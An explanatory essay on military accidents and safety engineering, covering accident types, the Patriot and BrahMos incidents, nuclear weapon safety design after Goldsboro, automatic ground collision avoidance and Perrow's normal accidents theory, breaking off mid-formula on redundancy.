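# Can engineering prevent accidents in weapons, command systems and military AI?

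## What a military accident is and what it means to control one

A military accident is an event in which a weapon, or the people and equipment that direct it, causes serious harm that its users did not intend. For example, a missile might launch during maintenance, or an air-defence battery might shoot down a friendly aircraft. A near miss is a dangerous chain of events that a safeguard, a person or luck stops before it does serious harm. Armed forces try to prevent accidents with safety devices, backup equipment, automation, testing and formal estimates of risk. They now have to do the same for learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer.

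Weapons are meant to do harm, so a military accident can't be defined simply as an event that causes harm. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates failures from accidents. A failure is a loss of intended function, and many failures hurt nobody. An accident is a failure that harms people the users did not mean to harm, or that does harm at a time or place they did not intend. This distinction was written for autonomous weapons, but it fits older ones as well.

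Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides control into two abilities. Users must be able to predict what a system will do in the conditions where they use it, including when it will fail, and to correct it once it goes wrong. Risk also has two parts, the likelihood of a failure and the damage the system can do before somebody stops it. An armed force can therefore make accidents rarer or less damaging, and a measure that achieves one may not affect the other.

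### Five kinds of unintended harm

In a component failure, one part breaks or contains a fault, and engineers can afterwards trace how it caused the harm. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed across the Pacific, a software fault that testing had missed shut down all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line. The air force nearly lost the aircraft.

Operator error means that a person departed from procedure or misjudged the situation. An Indian court of inquiry attributed India's accidental firing of a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 to operator error.

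A system accident is serious harm from several small failures that interact in a way nobody foresaw or could follow at the time. Scharre classes the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in April 2003 as a system accident. Electronic interference probably gave a Patriot air-defence battery a false missile track. The operator brought the battery to readiness without realising that in its current mode it would then fire by itself, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

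Enemy action includes direct attacks, such as Iraq's ballistic missile strikes in the same war, and harm that an enemy causes through the victim's own equipment. The US Department of Defense lists jamming, false signals, decoys and cyber attack among the causes of weapon failure, and it kept its list of causes when it revised its policy in 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

The remaining kind of accident is the mistaken attack, in which someone deliberately fires at an object and hits it, but is wrong about what it is. In the first week of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew fired at what they thought was a missile homing on their radar and killed the two crew of a British Tornado jet. A mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces is called fratricide, or friendly fire.

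### Why investigators classify the same event differently

These categories are harder to separate in real cases than in theory. The official explanation of the BrahMos launch moved from one to another within six months. Two days after the launch, India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Four days later, the defence minister addressed parliament and left the phrase out. Officers and analysts quoted by The Wire took the omission as a hint of human error. In August, the court of inquiry found that three officers had deviated from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022).

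One of the three then went to the Delhi High Court and accused two other officers of overriding on-screen warnings that the weapon was live. The air force rejected his charges. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani institute with an obvious interest in the matter, concluded from the same petition that the launch was not an accident. If the petition is right about the warnings, an engineer might see a design fault, because the system let the officers override them.

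Some of this is ordinary uncertainty about facts, and some of it depends on who is investigating. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, argues that accident investigators are not impartial. They tend to blame operators first, because the organisation can then replace or retrain them and leave the system alone. He adds that investigators who find conditions A and B at the scene will blame them, but seldom visit places where both were present and no accident happened.

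Explanations of the Patriot shootings also differ. A Royal Air Force board attributed the Tornado's loss to a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation. US Army investigators criticised a culture among Patriot crews of "trusting the system without question". Accounts of the F/A-18 shooting differ even on whether an operator approved the launch. Scharre describes a battery that launched automatically, while a 2019 study from the Center for Naval Analyses, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes an operator who approved the machine's recommendation without checking it independently. The shooting is a system accident in Scharre's account, while the study gives the operator a much larger role in causing it.

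### Complexity, coupling and redundancy

Whether a small failure spreads depends on two properties of a system, and the first is how complex its interactions are. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another through paths that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Perrow contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. On the assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. The chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble can appear somewhere that seems unconnected to its cause. Operators often have to infer what is happening from indirect readings, some of which may be wrong.

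Coupling is tight when one event leads to the next with little time, slack or opportunity to intervene. A system can be tightly coupled without being complex. If a dam gives way, nobody can stop the water, but everybody understands what has happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can reverse a bad decision next week or find a substitute for an absent teacher. The accidents Perrow describes require both complexity and tight coupling. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* gives an example in which two failures start a fire and silence the alarm. If people had hours to respond, somebody would smell the smoke. According to Scharre, the Patriot battery in the F/A-18 case left no such time, because bringing it to readiness was in effect an order to fire.

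Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, which means adding components, channels or checks that are meant to work if the first one fails. A skydiver's reserve parachute is a simple example. If each of two safeguards fails once in every hundred times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten thousand times.

However, this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that a single cause disables both safeguards once in a thousand demands. The pair then fails about eleven times in ten thousand, and nearly all of those failures come from the shared cause. This is a common-cause failure, and improving either safeguard does little to prevent it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines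 at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them.

An operator's error can share a cause with a machine's failure. Scharre counts three independent systems that failed before the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado: the automatic classification, the human operator, and the identification friend or foe equipment, which queries an aircraft electronically and treats a valid coded reply as friendly. But the battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace and relied on what the Patriot showed them. Because they were checking the machine mainly against its own display, they were less independent of it than Scharre's count suggests.

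### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers can measure it for a single valve on a bench. A system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. Testing the valve alone cannot show whether the plant is safe, because that depends on how the valve affects everything around it.

Dulac and colleagues, three engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrate the gap with the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced a spurious signal when they deployed during descent. The software, as instructed, treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both worked to specification. A backup computer running the same instructions would also have shut off the engines.

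Conversely, a system can be unreliable but safe. In 1983, Soviet procedure required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to report the American missile launches that his warning system showed. He correctly judged them false and reported a malfunction instead, which made him an unreliable component by the standard of his instructions.

Preventing accidents can interfere with a military's mission. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a navy could reduce its carrier-landing accidents by flying only in perfect weather with its most experienced pilots, but it would not be training for combat.

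### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify human control by what the machine does when no person makes a decision. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can watch it and intervene in time.

The main difference along this scale is how much damage a fault can do before anyone corrects it. Scharre compares weapons that attack enemy radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has picked, and he counts this as in the loop, although nobody steers the missile after launch. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and attack a radar that nobody chose in advance.

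If the HARM and the Harpy had the same faulty recognition software, the HARM would have only a short time and a narrow view in which to find a wrong target, and its crew could hold back the next shot. The Harpy would have far longer to find one, and its operators may have no way to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone with several missiles and no human in the loop could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition. Because identical weapons carry identical software, a whole fleet could also make the same error at once, which thousands of people seldom do.

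The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are less precise in practice than they sound. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes operator-supervised weapons, so it covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites definitions that separate the two by whether an operator can override the machine. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, has advertised "man-in-the-loop" override, though most writers would call a power to override "on the loop". Department of Defense policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not prescribe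 any of the three arrangements.

Having a person in the loop does not by itself guarantee control. A supervisor needs time to notice a fault, work out what it is and act, and a fast weapon may not leave enough. Scharre compares such a supervisor to an inattentive passenger who has a steering wheel in a self-driving car at motorway speed. Even a person with the power to approve a machine's actions may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

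### How war differs from civil industry

Most accident theory comes from power stations, chemical works and aviation, and it needs adjustment before it applies to war. The largest difference is that in war an enemy is looking for ways to make the equipment fail, by breaking into its software, feeding it false signals, or learning to exploit its predictable behaviour. Ordinary failure statistics are therefore less reliable, because a fault that turns up once in a million random trials can turn up every time once an opponent has learned how to trigger it.

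Militaries can also rarely practise under real conditions. The researchers who presented aircraft carriers as a model of safe operation observed them in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying in bad weather with little consequence. Dulac and colleagues found no figures comparing carrier accident rates in peace and in combat. Some operations are too dangerous or politically awkward to rehearse at all, as the political scientist Scott Sagan notes in a comparison that UNIDIR reproduces.

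Forces prepare for the war they expect. American Patriot units went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attack, but in the first thirty days they met nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft. A system that wrongly attacked only one in ten thousand of those sorties would still have shot at about four, nearly half the number of missile attacks.

Holding fire can also be dangerous. Civil operators can often make a system safer by stopping it, for instance by halting a production line or keeping an aircraft on the ground. But an air-defence crew who hold fire against a real missile may die, along with the people they were protecting. UNIDIR describes nuclear warning and launch systems as a compromise between keeping the weapons secure and keeping them ready to launch at very short notice. A stricter rule for firing reduces wrongful attacks but increases failures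 to fire at real threats. Only better information, or more time to use it, reduces both. Commanders may deliberately give up some information or time, for instance by ordering radio silence to preserve surprise even though this stops them monitoring a weapon they have sent out.

### Four views of what control can achieve

One view is that sound engineering and measured risk targets can reduce accidents to a negligible level. Perrow and his followers argue that accidents are inherent in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Researchers who study high reliability organisations, which have far fewer serious accidents than their hazardous technology would suggest, argue that disciplined organisations can prevent accidents. Others argue that designers and buyers create the conditions for most accidents before a crew uses the weapon. There is some evidence on the questions that divide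 these views: whether added safeguards lower the risk or create new ways to fail, whether crews can catch a machine's errors in time, and whether tests can show that a learned system is reliable in conditions nobody has tested. It also matters whether human review still finds wrong targets when AI speeds up the work, what new weaknesses the controls introduce, and whether limits on a weapon's use can prevent the accidents that engineering cannot.

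## The view that accidents can be engineered down to negligible levels

Engineers who defend technical control argue that designers can make a weapon stop working when parts break or people make mistakes, and can reduce the remaining risk until it is too small to matter. Their best evidence is that American bombers have crashed, burned and broken up in the air with nuclear bombs aboard, and none of those bombs has produced a nuclear explosion. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) quotes a former president of Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of complete American nuclear weapons. In 1977 he described the aim as a "vanishingly small risk" of detonation.

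### The Pentagon's system safety standard

The US armed forces apply a general version of this approach to the equipment they buy, under the standard MIL-STD-882. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), covers hardware and software. It requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible, and otherwise to minimise the risk.

AcqNotes' *System Safety*, part of a reference guide to American defence procurement, describes how engineers deal with hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident. They first list the hazards, then rate how severe each accident would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how likely it is, from improbable to frequent. The two ratings together give a level of risk. The engineers then record the possible remedies and estimate how far each would reduce that risk.

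The standard ranks the remedies. An earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, listed four in order of preference: design for minimum risk, add safety devices, provide warning devices, and develop procedures and training. Each step down the list makes safety depend more on how people behave under pressure. Suppose a ship's gun can swing far enough to point at the ship's own mast. The best remedy is to move the gun, and the next best is a switch that cuts the firing circuit whenever the gun points that way. A buzzer is worse because a gunner has to hear it and react in time. A rule against firing in that direction is worse still because a gunner has to remember it in a fight.

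Some risk usually remains, and an official with the proper authority must formally accept it. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a representative of the equipment's users must agree before the official accepts any risk rated "Serious" or "High". If later accidents show that the risk is higher than the engineers thought, the higher risk also needs an official's acceptance.

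The Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety*, another earlier edition, set a goal of "zero mishaps". It also required programmes to reduce risk to a level that the appropriate authority found acceptable. In practice, then, an official accepts some remaining risk and depends on somebody having estimated it well.

### Goldsboro and the sealed bomb

Nuclear designers must meet a requirement they call "always/never". The weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. Weaver (2014) explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the two halves conflict, because a switch that blocks an accidental detonation can also fail to close in an authorised attack. If a weapon needs three switches to close, and each sticks once in a thousand attempts, about three weapons in a thousand will be duds. In the late 1950s the US Army objected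 to an extra safety switch on missile warheads for this reason.

At first, crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. A crash could set off the conventional explosive, but without the core there could be no nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed weapons, which have the core built in. They were easier to maintain, quicker to use and suitable for long-range missiles, but they had to rely on switches and sensors for the safety that physical separation had provided.

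In August 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Six months later, a Sandia study concluded that keeping weapons ready for use made safety a matter of "playing percentages".

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. A detonation would have been about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

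The first bomb's parachute opened. The breakup had pulled out the pins that kept the bomb's generator from supplying power, and the bomb began the steps it would have followed in an attack. Three of its four safety mechanisms failed or operated as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. The fourth, a switch still set to "safe", stopped the firing signal from reaching the explosive.

The second bomb's parachute didn't open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery the bomb needed to detonate. When the bomb hit the ground, the shock turned the indicator on its switch to "armed" and broke the contacts inside the switch.

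The last barrier on the first Goldsboro bomb worked as its designers intended, so someone who trusts layers of protection can count the accident as a success. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, disagreed. He called the device a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" and pointed out that crews had flown other bombs with it in the armed position because of shorted wires or human error. Weaver explains that small motors turned many of these switches when they received 28 volts from the aircraft, and that loose wires in a bomber that was breaking up might supply the same voltage.

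The old design therefore left it to chance whether the wrong two wires touched as the aircraft broke up. The bomb's sensors were little help, because a bomb falling from a broken aircraft goes through much the same changes in acceleration and air pressure as one that a crew has released.

In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire with five nuclear weapons aboard. According to Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, the weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Engineers couldn't list every possible accident in advance, so they needed a design whose safety did not depend on such a list.

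### Numerical limits on accidental detonation

The first attempts to set a numerical limit on the risk of accidental nuclear explosions were rough. One Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept such explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed a limit of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, according to Weaver, it was often unclear whether a quoted probability applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Only some agencies included the chance of the accident itself in their figures.

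In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for nuclear weapons, issued the criteria that American designers still follow in essentially the same form. He distinguished normal environments, such as routine storage and transport, from abnormal ones, such as a crash or a fire. In a normal environment the weapon must remain fully reliable. In an abnormal one it no longer has to work, but it must stay safe. The limits apply until the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming:

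| Environment | Highest permitted probability of accidental nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal | One in a billion per weapon over its lifetime |
| Abnormal | One in a million per weapon in each accident or exposure |

In Wolfgang's version of the criteria, a detonation counts as nuclear if it yields more than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The limit for abnormal environments assumes the accident has already happened, so designers can't meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. The limit for normal environments is very small, but the risk adds up across a large arsenal. For ten thousand weapons that each serve for twenty years, it allows a combined risk of about one in two million a year.

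Walske also required every weapon to be one-point safe. The conventional explosive in a bomb has to squeeze the core evenly to produce a nuclear explosion. A crash or fire is likely to set off the explosive at a single point, which squeezes the core unevenly. In a one-point-safe weapon, such an explosion has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear detonation.

A one-point-safe weapon can still spread plutonium. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground. Neither bomb produced a nuclear detonation, but the United States had to remove about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

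### Strong links, weak links and coded locks

Around the time of Walske's letter, Sandia formed a safety group that tested how weapon components behaved in accidents. Earlier designers had assumed that heat would open soldered joints, or that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. The tests proved some of these assumptions false. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact could force a switch closed. The group filled a room with burned circuit boards to show visiting officials what it had found.

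Their new approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, has three main principles. The first is isolation. A metal barrier surrounds the parts the weapon needs for a nuclear detonation and keeps out electrical energy that could set them off.

Isolation can't be complete, because an authorised signal has to get through. It passes through a strong link, a switch that is meant to stay in its safe position even when an accident destroys it. Under the second principle, incompatibility, the strong link responds only to a complex pattern called a unique signal. Fire, lightning and crossed wires are extremely unlikely to produce this pattern. The weapon does not hold the pattern until a crew deliberately arms it, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. At Goldsboro, by contrast, a plain 28-volt signal might have been enough to arm the bomb.

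The third principle, inoperability, is needed because no barrier can survive every fire. Designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently before the barrier does. It might contain a material that melts at a known temperature, well below the temperature at which the barrier fails. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to break long before the steel around it fails.

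Donnell calls the result "assured safety", meaning that the weapon stays safe whether or not its designers foresaw the accident. It is the best argument for technical control in the nuclear record. Engineers have to make sure that a fire destroys the weak link before the barrier, but they do not have to predict how the fire will start or how hot it will get. They can base the design on melting points instead of on how people will behave. A shared cause usually defeats safeguards, but in this design it helps, because the fire that threatens the barrier also disables the bomb. The weak link must still heat up in time wherever the fire starts, and the laboratories use computer models and physical tests to check how the whole weapon behaves.

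Coded locks address a different danger, that someone might use a weapon without permission. Crawford (2023) explains that guards once protected nuclear cores mainly with vaults and a rule that no one could enter alone. Sealed weapons allowed designers to put security devices inside the bomb. A coded lock, known in the United States as a permissive action link, blocks arming until someone enters the right code. It can stop a thief or a rogue officer, but it does not by itself make the weapon safe in a fire. Donnell writes that most of the small changes made after a military review in the late 1950s guarded against deliberate misuse, which left the problem of accidents largely unsolved.

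### The arithmetic of independent safeguards

Engineers can't directly test whether a safety device fails only once in a million times. Wolfgang estimates they would need to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factories would ever make for the weapons. Engineers therefore combine several devices that are each allowed to fail more often. Donnell gives a minimum of three safety subsystems for each weapon, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones.

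Suppose that three barriers each fail once in every thousand demands, and that an accident causes harm only if all three fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,

or one in a billion. Now add a common-cause failure that disables all three barriers once in every 100,000 demands. The cause might be a defect from the same factory, or the same mistaken belief about how solder behaves in a fire. If *p* is the chance that one barrier fails by itself and *c* is the chance of the shared cause, the total is

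*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*³ ≈ 0.00001 + 0.000000001 = 0.000010001.

This is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure from the first calculation. Making each barrier ten times more reliable, or adding a fourth barrier vulnerable to the same cause, would leave the total almost unchanged. To keep the total near one in a billion, engineers would have to make shared causes about that rare, and no test could confirm that they had.

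Weaver accepts this limitation and adds that independence gets harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. Goldsboro shows how wrong it can be to multiply the failure probabilities. If each of the first bomb's four mechanisms had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, exactly three would fail in about four of every billion accidents. Three did fail within a few years of the first sealed bombs, because the breakup of the aircraft acted on several mechanisms at once.

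### What the absence of a detonation proves

Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. This record is good evidence that a crash or fire was never likely to set off a nuclear explosion. At Palomares, the conventional explosive in two bombs went off without a nuclear yield, which gives some direct support to one-point safety.

The record of 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation is very weak evidence that the probability is as low as one in a million. If all 32 had been equally dangerous, the record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a probability above about 9 per cent per accident. It supports even less than that, because many of the early accidents involved bombs without their cores in place, which could not have caused a nuclear explosion. To support one in a million from the accident record alone, the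 United States would need about three million accidents without a nuclear detonation. Sandia's safety group recognised this problem in the late 1960s, so it turned to the physics of how parts fail.

The new design also can't explain most of the safety record, because Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety had reached only half of the American stockpile by 1990, according to Weaver. In the mid-1970s, a formal review found that engineers could not calculate how unsafe the existing weapons were in some kinds of accident. Senior officials decided that, since no accidental detonation had occurred, they could order more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. Sandia then identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a paper on a later expert review, reported that most of the stockpile still needed to be modified or retired to meet the modern criteria.

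Accidents have also become rarer for reasons unrelated to bomb design. The air force stopped flying bombers on airborne alert the day after one crashed near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, so fewer weapons were exposed to crashes. Weaver dates the most recent nuclear weapon accident to 1980, although less serious incidents have continued. In 2008 a maintenance crew at a Minuteman missile silo in Wyoming found that a fire had burned there unnoticed five days earlier. It had destroyed cables leading to the missile but left the warhead undamaged.

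The case for the newer weapons therefore depends mainly on their design. Participants at a 2012 workshop that Weaver cites were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads, which one called "not something I lose sleep over". They worried more about security and command and control. Designing a bomb so that it can't detonate by accident doesn't stop a government from firing it on purpose because of a false alarm.

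### Automation as a remedy for human error

Armed forces can sometimes prevent accidents by letting machines act in situations where people make mistakes that machines do not. The clearest military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops fighter pilots from flying into the ground. A pilot may become distracted or disoriented, or lose consciousness in a hard turn, and crash an aircraft that is working perfectly. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, US Air Force Research Laboratory, 2024).

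The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. MIL-STD-882 ranks safety devices like this one above warnings, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Both pages are undated, so one count may be older. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system also saved three F-22 stealth fighters. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing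 in Alaska* says only one of those three saves, over Alaska in June 2020, is completely confirmed.

The counts come mostly from organisations that developed or operate the system, but some of the cases are hard to dispute. In one, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness, and the aircraft had already begun to recover when he came round. Before the system entered service, its backers predicted that it would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet, according to DefenceTalk. By Lockheed Martin's count, it has already saved more than 10 people.

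Testing gave better evidence for this system than it could for a nuclear bomb. By autumn 2010 the air force had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests resembled real flying, the system fails in fewer than about one recovery in 550, with 95 per cent confidence. A nuclear safety device with that failure rate would need backup devices, but for a pilot who is about to hit the ground, the system is an enormous improvement.

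Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy is also to install the system on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft. A test pilot quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory warned colleagues not to use it "as a crutch", since a pilot who counted on being rescued might take more risks.

The same fault can also affect both Auto GCAS and the aircraft it protects. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared during a night mission after its pilot reported a mission computer fault. The fault prevented him from seeing his flight path or working out his altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and Taiwan's air force pressed the United States to deliver it sooner.

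But a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) said that Auto GCAS would not have worked if that computer had failed, because it takes its data from the same computer. An earlier upgrade had replaced three separate units with this one computer. If he is right, a single fault could have cut off information that both the pilot and Auto GCAS needed.

Preventing a collision with the ground is unusually well suited to automation. The task involves no adversary trying to deceive the system, and pulling up is almost always right when a crash is seconds away. A weapon that chooses targets has no equivalent action, since holding fire may also lead to deaths.

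Governments nevertheless want to apply the same formal methods to autonomous weapons. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the standard requires programmes to assess the hazards of artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons as part of system safety. In 2019 a group of government experts at the United Nations affirmed that risk assessment should be part of the design, testing and use of new weapon technologies.

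Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose rating the likelihood and severity of harm, and the strength of the knowledge behind those ratings. The knowledge rating is likely to be low for a machine-learning system. Its engineers can't predict its errors from a known physical property, such as a melting point, so they have to rely much more on testing, which may not cover the conditions of war.

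## The view that accidents are inherent in complex systems

Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. Armed forces own several such systems. If he is right, better engineering can make their accidents rarer but can't rule them out.

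### Perrow's argument

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Any part of a system can fail, and he includes the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings. Designers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, which work well against anticipated failures. But in a complex and tightly coupled system, small failures can combine to get past these safeguards and spread before the operators work out what is happening.

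On this view, accidents can happen even when no one is careless. In the purest case, according to Perrow, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer traces the Three Mile Island accident to a blocked water filter. Moisture leaking from the filter tripped the valves that sent cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves happened to be closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have warned the operators. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light misled them. They cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, which made things worse. About two hours into the accident, somebody who had just arrived saw what was wrong. More than half the core melted. Perrow says that three of the four failures had happened before and any one of them alone would have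 been easy to handle.

Perrow's last premise is that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs local discretion as well as central control, and he doubts that any organisation can fully supply both together. When small failures interact in unexpected ways, only the people close to the equipment can make sense of them, so they need the freedom to depart from procedure. When trouble spreads fast, only people at the top can see the state of the whole system, and they need others to carry out their orders immediately. A dam can manage with central control and a university with local discretion. Perrow found that designers and managers usually leaned towards central control.

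Nuclear warning has the same difficulty. Stanislav Petrov's superiors needed him to report an attack without stopping to argue, because they might have only minutes to respond. They also needed him to disbelieve the equipment when it was wrong, and in 1983 he could do that only by breaking the reporting rule.

### Where military systems fall on the chart

Perrow sorted systems on a chart with two axes, one for interactions and one for coupling. Some of his entries are:

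| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, welfare agencies, "military adventures" |

Linear interactions follow the planned sequence of work or are at least easy to see. Perrow puts nuclear weapons and early warning in the upper right cell, where system accidents are most likely. He puts military adventures in the same cell as universities, presumably because commanders can usually delay an operation or find another way to carry it out. The chart has no entry for air-defence batteries, but the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 would belong next to early warning, at least on Scharre's account.

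A system can be complex without being technically advanced. Extracts from the book's 1999 edition, posted online as *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), describe a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped through to the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread it. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and retreated. They believed the oil was still producing explosive gas, but three small gas tanks stored behind the door had burst in the heat. These parts affected each other only because they were close together, as fuel and ammunition are on a warship.

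Loose coupling does not protect every part of a military operation. Perrow cites Scott Snook's study of two American fighters that shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq in the 1990s. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had flown past once to look at them. Snook found many small mistakes and poor coordination between the organisations involved. Perrow considers the hundreds of corrective steps that followed largely irrelevant, and notes that this was one sortie gone wrong out of more than a thousand.

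### Why a backup can make things worse

Perrow thinks that redundancy often adds to the danger. Dulac and colleagues reject his general conclusion but find this argument compelling. They cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where designers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

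One reason is that every added part can interact with the parts already there. If any two parts can affect each other, ten parts form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Doubling the parts gives designers about four times as many interactions to check, before they consider combinations of three or more. Perrow's book cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that common-cause failures result from "adding complexity to system designs". Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent such failures.

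Backups also hide faults. A system with a spare keeps running when a part breaks, so the fault may go unnoticed until the spare fails too. Automation can have a similar effect when designers treat it as a spare for human judgement. UNIDIR calls this the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine takes over a person's task and changes nothing else. Aircraft with correctly working autopilots have crashed because the pilots misunderstood what the autopilot was doing.

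People may also take more risks when they feel protected, as the test pilot feared with automatic ground collision avoidance. Scott Sagan applied this idea to nuclear security after the attacks of September 2001, when American officials rushed to add guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he warned that extra guards could reduce security. One of them might be working for the attackers, each might rely on the others to keep watch, and managers who felt safer might accept new risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation did not measure how often extra guards reduce security at real sites.

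Whether a particular backup helps depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the main safeguard fails, *q* the chance that the backup then fails too, and *r* the chance that the backup causes an accident by itself. Without the backup, the risk is *p*. With it, the risk is roughly

*pq* + *r*,

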